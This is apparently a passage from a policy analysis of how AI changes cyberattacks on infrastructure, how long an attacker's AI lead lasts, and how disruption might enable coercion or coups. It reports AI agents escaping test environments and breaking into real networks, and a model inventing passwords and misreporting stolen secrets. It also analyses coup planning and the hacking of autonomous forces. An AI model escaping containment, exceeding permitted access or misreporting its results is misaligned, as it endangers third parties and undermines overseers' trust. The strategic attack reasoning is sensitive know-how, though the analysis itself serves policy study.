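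The defence contractor Booz Allen ranks AI models by how far they get through a seven-stage attack, from scouting a network to taking over its central accounts. In the company's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a leading model completes all seven stages on a real network without human help. Booz Allen sells AI work for both attack and defence, and urges the United States to speed up both. Its finding is still plausible, because AISI has no such interest and reached a similar result. Booz Allen also points out that a model's score depends heavily on the tools and instructions around it, so testing the model alone can understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

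### Predicting the effects

An attacker who wants to coerce a government has to know roughly what an attack will do. The government can ignore an attack that is too weak, while one that is too strong may start a war or leave the attacker with nothing to offer in return for concessions.

AI should help attackers reduce the technical part of the uncertainty. A model given the equipment's manuals might catch a mistake like the one that spoiled the most destructive part of the 2016 attack near Kyiv. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a company that protects industrial systems, says attackers once had to obtain the devices themselves or study technical manuals at length. Other experts in the article think AI now reduces that work.

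Current models are better at finding flaws than at judging what will happen when someone uses them. The security company XBOW had ten experts examine Mythos Preview. They rated it excellent at finding flaws in web applications but only mediocre at judging whether commands are safe, calling its answers "Technically right, practically wrong", according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Newer models have since overtaken Mythos Preview, so the weakness may have shrunk. Such a weakness still matters most in a power station, where an unexpected command can stop equipment that the attacker meant to leave alone.

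XBOW also found that the model did worse without access to the running system than without the source code, even when the flaw was purely in the code. Many flaws arise from how an owner has configured and connected the system's parts. An attacker therefore cannot work only on a copy of the software and at some point has to examine the live target, where somebody may see it.

The rest of the uncertainty is about what people will do. Better knowledge of controllers would not have helped DarkSide predict that Colonial would close its own pipeline, or that drivers would start panic-buying. An attacker might use AI to model a rival's economy or its leaders' likely decisions, but nobody has published a test of how well that works. Governments often misjudge each other even with thousands of analysts.

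### Secrecy

Governments classify their hacking tools because a target that learns of a tool can defend against it. As a result, the officers planning a military campaign may not know what their own hackers can do, and hackers may need approval from several offices before using a tool. AI agents do not change these rules, and a government may add new ones before it lets an AI system handle secret material.

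AI could still make secrecy easier by reducing the number of people involved. Stuxnet needed spies, programmers, nuclear engineers and laboratory staff in two countries, and officials eventually told a journalist about it. If AI agents did most of the technical work, a dozen people might be able to run an operation of that size. Fewer people would need clearances, and fewer could leak the plan or refuse to take part. A company or small faction with advanced AI would not have a government's classification system, although it would also lack a government's spies. This is speculation, since there is no public evidence on how AI has changed secret operations, but it suggests that the secrecy limit mainly affects large bureaucracies such as the US government.

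### Weaknesses in cryptography

In most of the evidence so far, AI does what human experts can already do, but faster and more cheaply. An exception is the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, which reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, and they are keeping the methods and the names of the algorithms secret.

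The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that the NCSC had confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, which is widely used in online finance.

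Cryptography hides messages and lets a computer check who wrote a piece of software. Sandworm had to break into M.E.Doc's maker before it could send out NotPetya as an update. An attacker who could forge a supplier's digital signature might be able to skip much of that work, and could do the same with many suppliers. Nobody outside the two companies and the governments they have briefed knows whether the new weaknesses allow anything like this. Even a serious weakness would mainly give the attacker access. The attacker would still have to learn how to operate the equipment and work out what effects that would have.

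### Attacks in 2026

In July 2026 hackers attacked more than 30 community water utilities in the United States. Around the same time, a British power plant went offline for four days. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) relays The Telegraph's report that suspected Iranian hackers had caused the shutdown. These attacks on operational technology coincided with a rapid improvement in AI, but the public evidence does not prove that AI can already shut down essential services.

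In August, American agencies warned in advisory AA26-231A that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a common type of industrial controller. The same type had played a key role in the attacks on the water systems, Sabin reports. But the agencies did not know who was behind the script, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI generated malware*. They blamed Iran in a different advisory, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published in April. The overlap in equipment makes a connection plausible, but it does not establish that Iran used AI or that AI caused the damage in July.

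There is even less evidence of AI in the British case. Mueller had medium confidence that the same group was responsible for the British and American attacks, but the public does not know what kind of plant the hackers attacked in Britain, which devices they reached or how they got in. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, so the NCSC may not have counted the July attack as one.

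Neither campaign did much damage. The hackers changed the water pressure in some American towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. A British minister described the plant as a "small-scale energy generator", and its four-day shutdown had no noticeable effect on the national supply. The shutdown lasted much longer than the blackouts in Ukraine, but the plant's owner may have had little reason to hurry because the grid could do without it. Neither Sabin nor Zorz mentions a demand, so the attacks are little evidence of whether such disruption gives attackers leverage.

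#### Espionage and extortion

AI's role is clearer in some cases of spying and theft. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that humans stepped in only at a few decisions. The group succeeded against a few of its targets. In February 2026 a hacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack, according to GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). The hacker used stolen passwords to get into devices that required no second proof of identity.

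| Attack | Suspected attacker | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Most of the technical work | A small number of successful break-ins |
| Widespread use of stolen passwords, February 2026 | A low-skilled hacker | Supported the attack through several commercial services | Several compromised devices |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | Iran-linked hackers | Unclear | Changes in water pressure, boil-water advice |
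| British power plant, July 2026 | Iran-linked hackers | No public evidence of a role | Four days offline |
| Industrial controllers, August 2026 | Unknown | Generated the attack script | Not separately reported |

Extortion is a good place to look for automation, because criminals want to reduce what they pay for labour. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. But the security company Orange Cyberdefense found that AI had not run any of the extortion cases it tracked, the Financial Times reported on 21 November 2026. Both findings can be true, because a criminal can use AI for much of the work and still choose the victims and conduct the negotiations. Security companies may also miss some automation, since they can't always tell from the traces on a victim's computers whether a person or an agent entered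 the commands. Anthropic can see what its customers ask for, but not what attackers do with other companies' models.

The NCSC has seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributes much of the rise to cheap open-weight models combined with software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Security testers originally built this software for their own work. The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published three weeks earlier, reports that officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws. Some hackers may therefore be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

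This pattern supports Sulmeyer's view that AI mainly adds labour. It also suggests that the least capable attackers are benefiting first. The security company CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). More attacks by low-skilled hackers would be expensive for society. But coercing a government takes damage that a well-funded defender cannot quickly repair, and there are few public examples of AI helping attackers cause such damage.

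### Automating the most difficult operations

People who expect AI to transform high-end operations argue mainly that it would save labour. In Sandworm's first blackout, the hackers needed five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to use them. If AI cut the first stage to a week, the second would still take fourteen months. If it also made the learning ten times faster, the two stages together would take about seven weeks. The largest gain therefore depends on how well AI can learn to use unfamiliar industrial equipment. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower is encouraging for attackers, although a simulated plant is simpler than a real one. Stuxnet's makers also needed real centrifuges for their tests, and an AI agent cannot copy those.

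Sceptics expect automation to produce more errors, earlier detection and less control. Whyte (2020), in *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects*, worried about moving technical skill from the hacker to an algorithm. The Chinese campaign of 2025 gave this concern some support. Claude sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have stolen secrets that were actually public. The human operators had to check its results, which reduced the labour it saved. Models have improved a lot since then, and they could hardly perform as they do on Zero Energy if they still made such mistakes often.

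Errors matter more when someone is watching. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders. An attacker who keeps trying until it succeeds or the defenders notice will succeed with probability

s / (s + d(1 − s)).

If s is 30 percent, as on Cooling Tower, an attacker on an unwatched network (d = 0) is certain to get in eventually. If half of all failures raise the alarm, its chance drops to 46 percent. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time would still have a 95 percent chance. Being able to retry many times is therefore a large advantage against careless defenders, but a much smaller one against careful defenders unless the model is also reliable. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think organisations can largely manage AI agents with established security measures, many of which make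 failed attempts more likely or easier to see.

Detection becomes harder to avoid as the number of targets grows. If each break-in has a 2 percent chance of discovery, an attacker with access to one network will probably stay hidden. With 100 networks, the chance that every break-in goes unnoticed is only 13 percent. AI makes it much easier to break into 100 networks, but each break-in still adds to the risk of discovery, so an attacker preparing to disrupt a whole country has to make each one very hard to detect.

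Discovering one intrusion does not necessarily stop the other 99. Defenders may do nothing, as the Ukrainian electricity companies did after finding Sandworm in their networks. An AI agent could also write different software for each target, so defenders who found one version would have trouble recognising the next. Attackers are already working on this. GAO reports that in June 2026 someone used several AI agents to test malicious software against different security products and find ways past them.

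#### Speed, intensity and control

In Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control, AI most clearly improves speed. It also raises intensity, because an attacker can work on more targets. These gains are consistent with the trade-off, since an attacker with AI may be faster than Sandworm at the same level of control and still have to give up some control to go even faster.

Recent incidents suggest that attackers may struggle to control AI agents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside their security tests in the summer of 2026. In an AISI exercise of 122 runs, an agent attacked a real software project. Booz Allen describes a model that escaped its test environment, broke into another company's network and found new flaws along the way. These incidents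 are evidence of skill as well as poor control. Such an agent could hit a neutral country or keep attacking after the victim had complied. The victim would have the same worry, which raises q in the inequality C < (p − q)H and makes compliance less attractive.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks AI favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. One plausible reason is that a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server can halt the defender's own business, while a criminal can usually tolerate crashing a few of the victim's computers. But a state that wants to switch off a rival's electricity, keep its hospitals running and restore everything after a concession has to be almost as careful as the defender. It would need people to check what its agents do, which would slow it down.

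A state with cheap AI labour could use it to make its attacks easier to control rather than faster. Its agents could rehearse each attack hundreds of times on a simulated copy of the target and write software that runs only on the intended network. The copy would have to be accurate, though, and building it might require months of undetected access to the real system. An attacker who only wants to disable a rival's systems can skip most of this work, so AI will probably make sabotage easier before it makes coercion easier.

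## How long an AI advantage in cyberattack would last

An attacker with better AI has limited time to use that advantage. Defenders find and fix the flaws the attacker exploits, rivals build or obtain AI of similar strength, and targets learn to run essential services without the affected computers. Fixing a flaw takes days in a web browser and can take years in a power station. Measurements from 2026 suggest that rivals catch up in about half a year. Few people have measured how quickly whole countries adapt, though individual companies have adapted in hours.

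### Finding and fixing flaws

To close a flaw, somebody has to find it, confirm it is real, write a fix (a patch), release it and install it on the machines that matter. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source projects use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteer maintainers.

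The browser Firefox benefited quickly. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both stronger models and better techniques for steering them and filtering their output. But Mozilla has paid engineers and can send updates straight to its users.

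Smaller projects have been much slower. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and that were still open. Two months earlier, it had counted 202 and 2,096. Open reports had more than doubled, while maintainers had fixed only 15 more flaws. At that pace, they would need over 50 years to fix the flaws still open.

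VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with Anthropic's total of 37,966 findings, but this is less informative because the total includes every crash or suspicion the model produced before anyone checked it, as Anthropic (2026) explains on its dashboard. It is fairer to compare the fixes with the 5,083 flaws that maintainers had fixed or received a report about, of which they had fixed about 4 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, so Glasswing may have done much more for commercial software than the public count suggests. Some reports also don't deserve a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service.

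Anthropic agrees that people are the bottleneck. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The software's maintainers then have to check the reports again. In the meantime, an attacker may find the same flaws using another model of similar strength.

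The wider industry has the same problem. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that by mid-November, companies and researchers had publicly disclosed 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

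The 1.4 percent figure is reassuring for defenders who can predict which flaws attackers will choose, because they can fix most of the others later. It is less reassuring about a state with a lead in AI, because it covers only known exploitation and so excludes zero-days that the state uses secretly or saves for a crisis.

### Installing the fixes

A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Turning a fix into a working exploit used to take skilled people weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much faster AI could do it. Mythos Preview built its first working exploit from a Firefox fix in just under an hour and had eight after roughly 12 hours. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to get these fixes from its public code repository to users.

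Windows has a similar gap. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organisation's devices, and it does not force a restart until day 11. Until then, attackers can learn from the patch about a flaw that many machines still have. A patch can therefore end the leader's exclusive knowledge of a flaw and let other attackers exploit it against operators who are slow to update.

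Industrial equipment is the slowest to patch, because engineers usually have to wait for planned maintenance, which may come only once a year. The supplier may have locked the software or may need to approve every change. Engineers also have to test each update first, because a crashed controller can stop the whole plant. NIST's guide gives industrial components a typical life of 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, so some industrial components outlast their supplier's support. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws in them.

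#### The November 2026 outages

Faster patching has its own risks. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists a series of failures that began on Thursday 12 November, when users in more than 70 countries reported that Microsoft Outlook was down. The next day the US aviation regulator grounded flights nationwide for longer than at any time since September 2001. On Monday customers of five large banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and United Airlines delayed departures for about 90 minutes. On Tuesday some of Apple's online services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed.

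Many people suspected that hackers had caused the disruptions, but on 18 November homeland security and intelligence officials told a House committee that the cause was routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a similar explanation. Banks and the NSA reportedly blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). One security executive told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

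This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The companies and agencies attributed the outages to ordinary causes, such as a network upgrade, a router or a software release, and the director of national intelligence saw no indication that the outages were related. Some of the outages may have had nothing to do with AI.

A bank might do better to install an update without testing it first. Suppose a week of testing reduces the chance that the update causes an outage from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and an outage costs $10 million. Testing then saves $150,000 on average. If an attack would cost $100 million, the bank should skip the tests whenever the chance of an attack that week is higher than 0.15 percent. For a power station, a failed update might do as much damage as an attack, which would raise the threshold to 1.5 percent. Waiting can therefore be the right choice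 for its operator, even though it gives an attacker more time.

An attacker could try to exploit this dilemma by publishing hundreds of flaws at once. It would lose the use of those flaws once they were fixed, but the target might damage its own services by rushing the fixes.

### Removing flaws for good

After defenders patch one flaw, the attacker can look for another. Defenders can get a more lasting result from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program cannot misbehave in some specified way. Someone writes down the property to be proved, for example that the program never reads memory outside its own area. A person or an AI then constructs a proof, and a small checking program verifies every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs that someone tried, a proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions.

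Proving software correct has been too expensive for most programs. Specialists spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. AI could make verification cheaper by writing the proofs, because a proof-checking program would reject any that contained a mistake.

However, a proof establishes only specific properties under specific conditions. For example, it might show that a program that does one thing at a time cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. That proof would not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. Proofs of this kind also would not have stopped the hackers at Colonial Pipeline or Change Healthcare, who logged in with stolen passwords. Most of the software that a modern economy uses has no such proof.

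Still, verification is the one defence here that stays effective as attackers get better AI, because no model can exploit an error that does not exist. Xiao and colleagues recommend the similar but easier step of rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust that rule out most memory errors. Both approaches require operators to replace old code, which may take owners of industrial equipment longer than installing a patch. Verification is therefore more likely to weaken attackers over several years than to end a lead that lasts a few months.

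### How quickly rivals catch up

The best public measure of how fast hacking ability spreads is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), using an index that combines the results of several cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

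Other estimates are shorter.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | July 2026 | Release dates of models with similar hacking ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Open-weight models in October with earlier closed ones | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

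AISI and Epoch agree more closely than their figures suggest. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. If we count from release to release, as AISI does, GLM-5.3 came out about four to six months after the closed models it matched. Raschka's figure covers general ability, so it is a weaker guide to hacking.

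The best open-weight models still trail the strongest closed ones at hacking by a few months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model around June 2026, and found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Some commentators think the gap has already closed, and *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that June that governments could no longer keep advanced hacking abilities from malicious users. Uren is right that a gap of a few months offers little lasting protection.

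A later experiment gives a rough check on these figures. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 turned fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. That was seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that had done similar work in Xiao and colleagues' study. The check is rough because the two tests used different set-ups and GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome.

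#### Unreleased models

All these estimates start from models that the researchers could test. A developer may have a stronger model months before anyone outside can test it, and may never release it. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December, for example, were still unreleased. If the leader had a private model six months ahead of the public ones, a measured lag of six and a half months would mean an actual lag of twelve and a half.

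The true gap could also be smaller, because a rival state may have unreleased models of its own or may steal the leader's. Epoch's estimate is best understood as the time until almost anyone can get a model as capable as today's best public ones.

Once a rival catches up, it can threaten the same harm in return and search its own systems for the flaws the leader has been using. But catching up does not automatically remove intruders already inside its networks. It also does not protect a third country that has no advanced AI and few skilled defenders, though that country can also download an open-weight model to help defend itself.

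### When both sides have the same tools

Once rivals catch up, what happens depends on whether equally good AI helps attackers or defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2021) that the advantage shifts as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and software attacks, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

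A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability x. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. The chance that a particular flaw meets this condition is x(1 − x), so the attacker gets in with probability

1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰.

When both sides search very little, the attacker may find nothing. As they search more, the attacker finds flaws the defender has overlooked. The share of flaws that only the attacker finds, x(1 − x), is largest when each side finds half of them. Beyond that point, the defender has fixed most of what the attacker finds.

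This assumes that the defender installs every fix. The last column of the table shows what happens if each fix has only a 50 percent chance of reaching the machine before the attack.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance, all fixes installed | Attacker's chance, half of fixes installed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | 99.9% |

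If patches are installed slowly, better AI on both sides never starts to favour the defender. Firefox may already be near the bottom of the middle column, while an old water plant is probably in the last one. The assumption that the two sides search independently is also doubtful, since similar models tend to find similar flaws. That overlap would help a defender who patches quickly, because the attacker would find fewer flaws that the defender had missed.

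Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected from earlier writers nine reasons why attackers might have the advantage and nine why defenders might, and considered how AI could affect each. Defenders, for example, design their own networks, can observe what happens in them, and benefit from the time an attack takes. Attackers, however, choose when to strike and need only one success, while defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems working reliably. Lohn concluded that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer.

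The survey is more useful for comparing targets than for predicting whether attackers or defenders will win overall. A large technology company can use AI to monitor its network and can change its software within days. A small water utility could in theory do the same, but it may have no staff to do it.

### Running without the affected systems

A target does not have to fix its computers to weaken a threat. It can also make them less necessary.

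Manual operation is the fastest remedy where it is possible. Ukrainian engineers ended both blackouts within hours by working the switches by hand. This requires hand controls and staff who know the equipment and can reach it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is expected to replace workers in critical infrastructure and leave fewer opportunities for people to step in. A utility that saves money by replacing workers may find it harder to resist coercion.

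Isolation means separating industrial controllers from office networks and the internet. An operator can cut the connections within minutes if it has planned for this, and some operators install devices that let data out but no commands in. Stuxnet still reached isolated controllers on a removable drive, and isolation does not stop malicious software that is already on the controllers. Its main benefit is that an operator who trusts the separation can keep a pipeline running after hackers lock the office computers, which Colonial did not feel able to do.

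An organisation can rebuild its systems from backups that the attacker cannot reach. These have to include the settings and programs of industrial controllers as well as office files. Restoring everything can take from days to months, as Maersk and Ireland's health service found. An old backup may also contain the intruder's software.

When an attack breaks equipment, repairs take longer without spare parts. Manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and a utility without a spare may wait more than a year for a new one. Countries can shorten the wait by storing spares and sharing them between companies, but they have to buy them before the attack.

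Even partial workarounds greatly reduce the harm. Suppose a complete outage does h of harm per day, and after two days manual work restores 80 percent of the service. A thirty-day attack then does 2h + 28 × 0.2h = 7.6h of harm instead of 30h. This reduces the attacker's leverage by about three quarters, even if the target hasn't fixed any of the flaws in its systems.

### Calculating the window

The usable window ends when the first of the three processes is complete. Preparation, disruption and bargaining all have to fit inside it:

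preparation + disruption + bargaining ≤ the shortest of (fixing, rivals, adaptation).

In this example, an attacker wants to coerce a government by threatening its electricity. Fixing the flaws, rivals catching up and the country's own preparations all start on the day the attacker gains its lead. If power stations stop for maintenance once a year, a new fix waits six months on average. Finding the flaws and testing the fixes adds three months, for a total of nine. Rivals take six and a half months to catch up, the middle of Epoch's range. The other figures are guesses: twelve months for the country to train staff and set up workarounds, three months for the attacker to prepare, half a month of disruption before the government takes the demand seriously, and two months of bargaining.

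The attacker needs five and a half months and has six and a half, which leaves a margin of one month. The next table changes one assumption at a time. A negative margin means the attacker runs out of time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Better for attacker | Margin | Worse for attacker | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing | 9 | 24 | 1 | 1 | −4.5 |
| Rivals | 6.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 4 | −1.5 |
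| Adaptation | 12 | 24 | 1 | 2 | −3.5 |
| Preparation | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 19 | −15 |
| Disruption | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 0.03 (one day) | 3 | 6 | −3 |

Preparation time affects the result most. The 19-month figure is how long Sandworm needed before its first blackout, without modern AI. Even if AI halved that time, the attacker would miss the window by five and a half months, and preparation would still affect the result more than any other assumption. Bargaining time has the next largest effect. Colonial took one day to pay, while a cabinet could easily argue for six months.

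Slower fixing and slower adaptation do not help this attacker, because rivals have caught up by then. The defender has to speed up only one of the three processes. The plan fails if the defender can fix its power stations or prepare its workarounds within five months, no matter how far ahead the attacker's AI is.

The attacker can improve its chances by gaining access before it has the lead, since it then needs only two and a half months instead of five and a half. This is realistic for a patient state, as Volt Typhoon's hackers kept access to some American networks for at least five years. Searching for hidden intruders may therefore protect a country more than patching a little faster. An attacker that hasn't prepared in advance but wants only to sabotage its rival can skip the bargaining, and then needs three and a half months.

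The formula assumes that each process ends the attacker's advantage suddenly, but in practice the attacker's power would fade as plants installed their fixes one by one. It also leaves out the target's reaction to the deadline. In the example, the attacker is ready after three months and has three and a half left. A government that knows this can stall, because the harm H in the inequality C < (p − q)H can't accumulate beyond that time. At the $30 million a day that one estimate gave for Costa Rica, the harm would total about $3.2 billion. A government might well accept that loss to keep its authority, even though it is large for a small country. The attacker would want to exaggerate how long its lead would last, and unreleased models would make that bluff harder to check.

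## From disruption to political control

An attacker with a few months' lead has to decide what to use it for. The smallest political aim is a single concession, such as the release of a prisoner. A larger aim is to paralyse opponents during a coup, an invasion or a disputed election, when a few hours may decide the outcome, and the largest is to establish lasting rule.

To extract a concession, an attacker needs a few leaders to agree and then deliver what they promised. If they promised to release a prisoner, their obedience can end once the prisoner has crossed the border. Paralysis requires no obedience from the target. The attacker's own people carry out the operation, and opponents only have to act too late to stop it. Ruling a country requires most of its people to follow instructions every day, indefinitely.

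| | One concession | Paralysis | Lasting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | A few leaders | The attacker's own forces | Officials, forces and most of the public |
| For how long | Until they deliver | Hours or days | Indefinitely |
| If the target disconnects | The harm falls, and so does the leverage | Commanders may lose touch with each other, which helps the attacker | The ruler loses the use of the machines too |
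| If the target refuses | The attacker has to do more harm or give up | It matters only if opponents can act by other means | The ruler has to arrest or replace people |
| If the target uses force | The concession may cost more than it is worth | The attempt fails if enough loyal troops arrive in time | The ruler needs an army |

How well disconnecting works as a defence depends on the attacker's aim. It protects a power company from threats, but an army that shuts down its own message network because hackers may be inside it can no longer coordinate.

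Paralysis also fits what hackers have achieved so far. A 75-minute blackout, like the second one in Ukraine, is too short to coerce a government but might be long enough for soldiers already in the capital to occupy a parliament.

### Turning an army's own machines against it

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a hacker might gain control of armed forces without recruiting soldiers. If an army had replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous robots and drones, whoever controlled their software would command them. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could disable some of these machines and take command of the rest.

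Forethought gives two reasons why someone might be able to hack enough machines at once, although this sounds implausible. Companies and governments are unlikely to release the best hacking AI widely, so a small group could have sole access to it. The machines may also share the same flaws, because contractors in a hurry might all use the leading AI to design them.

The plotters wouldn't need the whole army. Forethought cites coups in which 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These forces won because other units stayed out of the fight. But French troops restored M'Ba within days, which shows that a small force can win the capital and then lose to a larger one from outside.

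An attacker can seize forces this way only if the army has already deployed autonomous weapons widely. Forethought judged in April 2025 that existing systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. Ukraine's millions of small attack drones do little to change this, because a weapon that explodes on use cannot guard a ministry. The attacker doesn't have to build an army but must wait for the target to build a suitable one, so the physical lag remains.

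Disabling forces is easier than commanding them, and it doesn't require autonomous weapons. Modern armies already depend on software for messages, fuel and maintenance. In *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed*, Luttwak (2016) lists rules for plotters, one of which is to immobilise any mobile forces outside the plot. Turkey's plotters left loyal tanks, helicopters and jets in working order, and met growing resistance. A cyberattack that grounded the helicopters and jets for a night would have helped them. But they had also broken Luttwak's first rule, to seize the head of government before doing anything else, which a hacker can't do remotely.

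Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations a year after Forethought's analysis, makes the disabling half of this argument more realistic. It reduces the number of skilled people a plot needs to cause a well-timed disruption, and smaller plots are easier to keep secret. If each member has a 5 percent chance of giving the plot away, a group of 50 has an 8 percent chance of staying hidden, while a group of ten has about a 60 percent chance. But the model mainly reduces the need to recruit programmers. The plotters still have to recruit soldiers, because better hacking doesn't provide robots to replace them.

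### What officers expect of each other

How much a brief disruption can achieve depends on what determines whether a coup succeeds. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of all coup attempts fail. Earlier writers had explained the outcome by comparing coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins.

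Singh instead treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). An officer who backs the losing side may go to prison or be shot, so officers try to guess which side their colleagues will choose. Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) reports that most of those Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their decision. They were also unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause, which The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes as Singh's explanation for why coups are rarely bloody.

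Plotters therefore try to make officers believe that most of the army has already joined. Australian Outlook gives Singh's term for this bluff, "making a fact". A small example shows why it can work. Suppose an army has 100 commanders, ten of them in the plot, and the other 90 will join only if they believe that at least 60 of the 100 have done so. If they know the truth, they stay loyal. The plotters then announce that 70 have joined. If a share s of the 90 believe it, the number who join is

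10 + 90s,

which reaches 60 when s is about 56 percent. Above that share, a commander who checks finds that at least 60 really have joined. That is enough to keep the new recruits, although the claim of 70 comes true only if about 67 percent believe it. Below it, the check reveals a minority, and the new recruits have good reason to desert.

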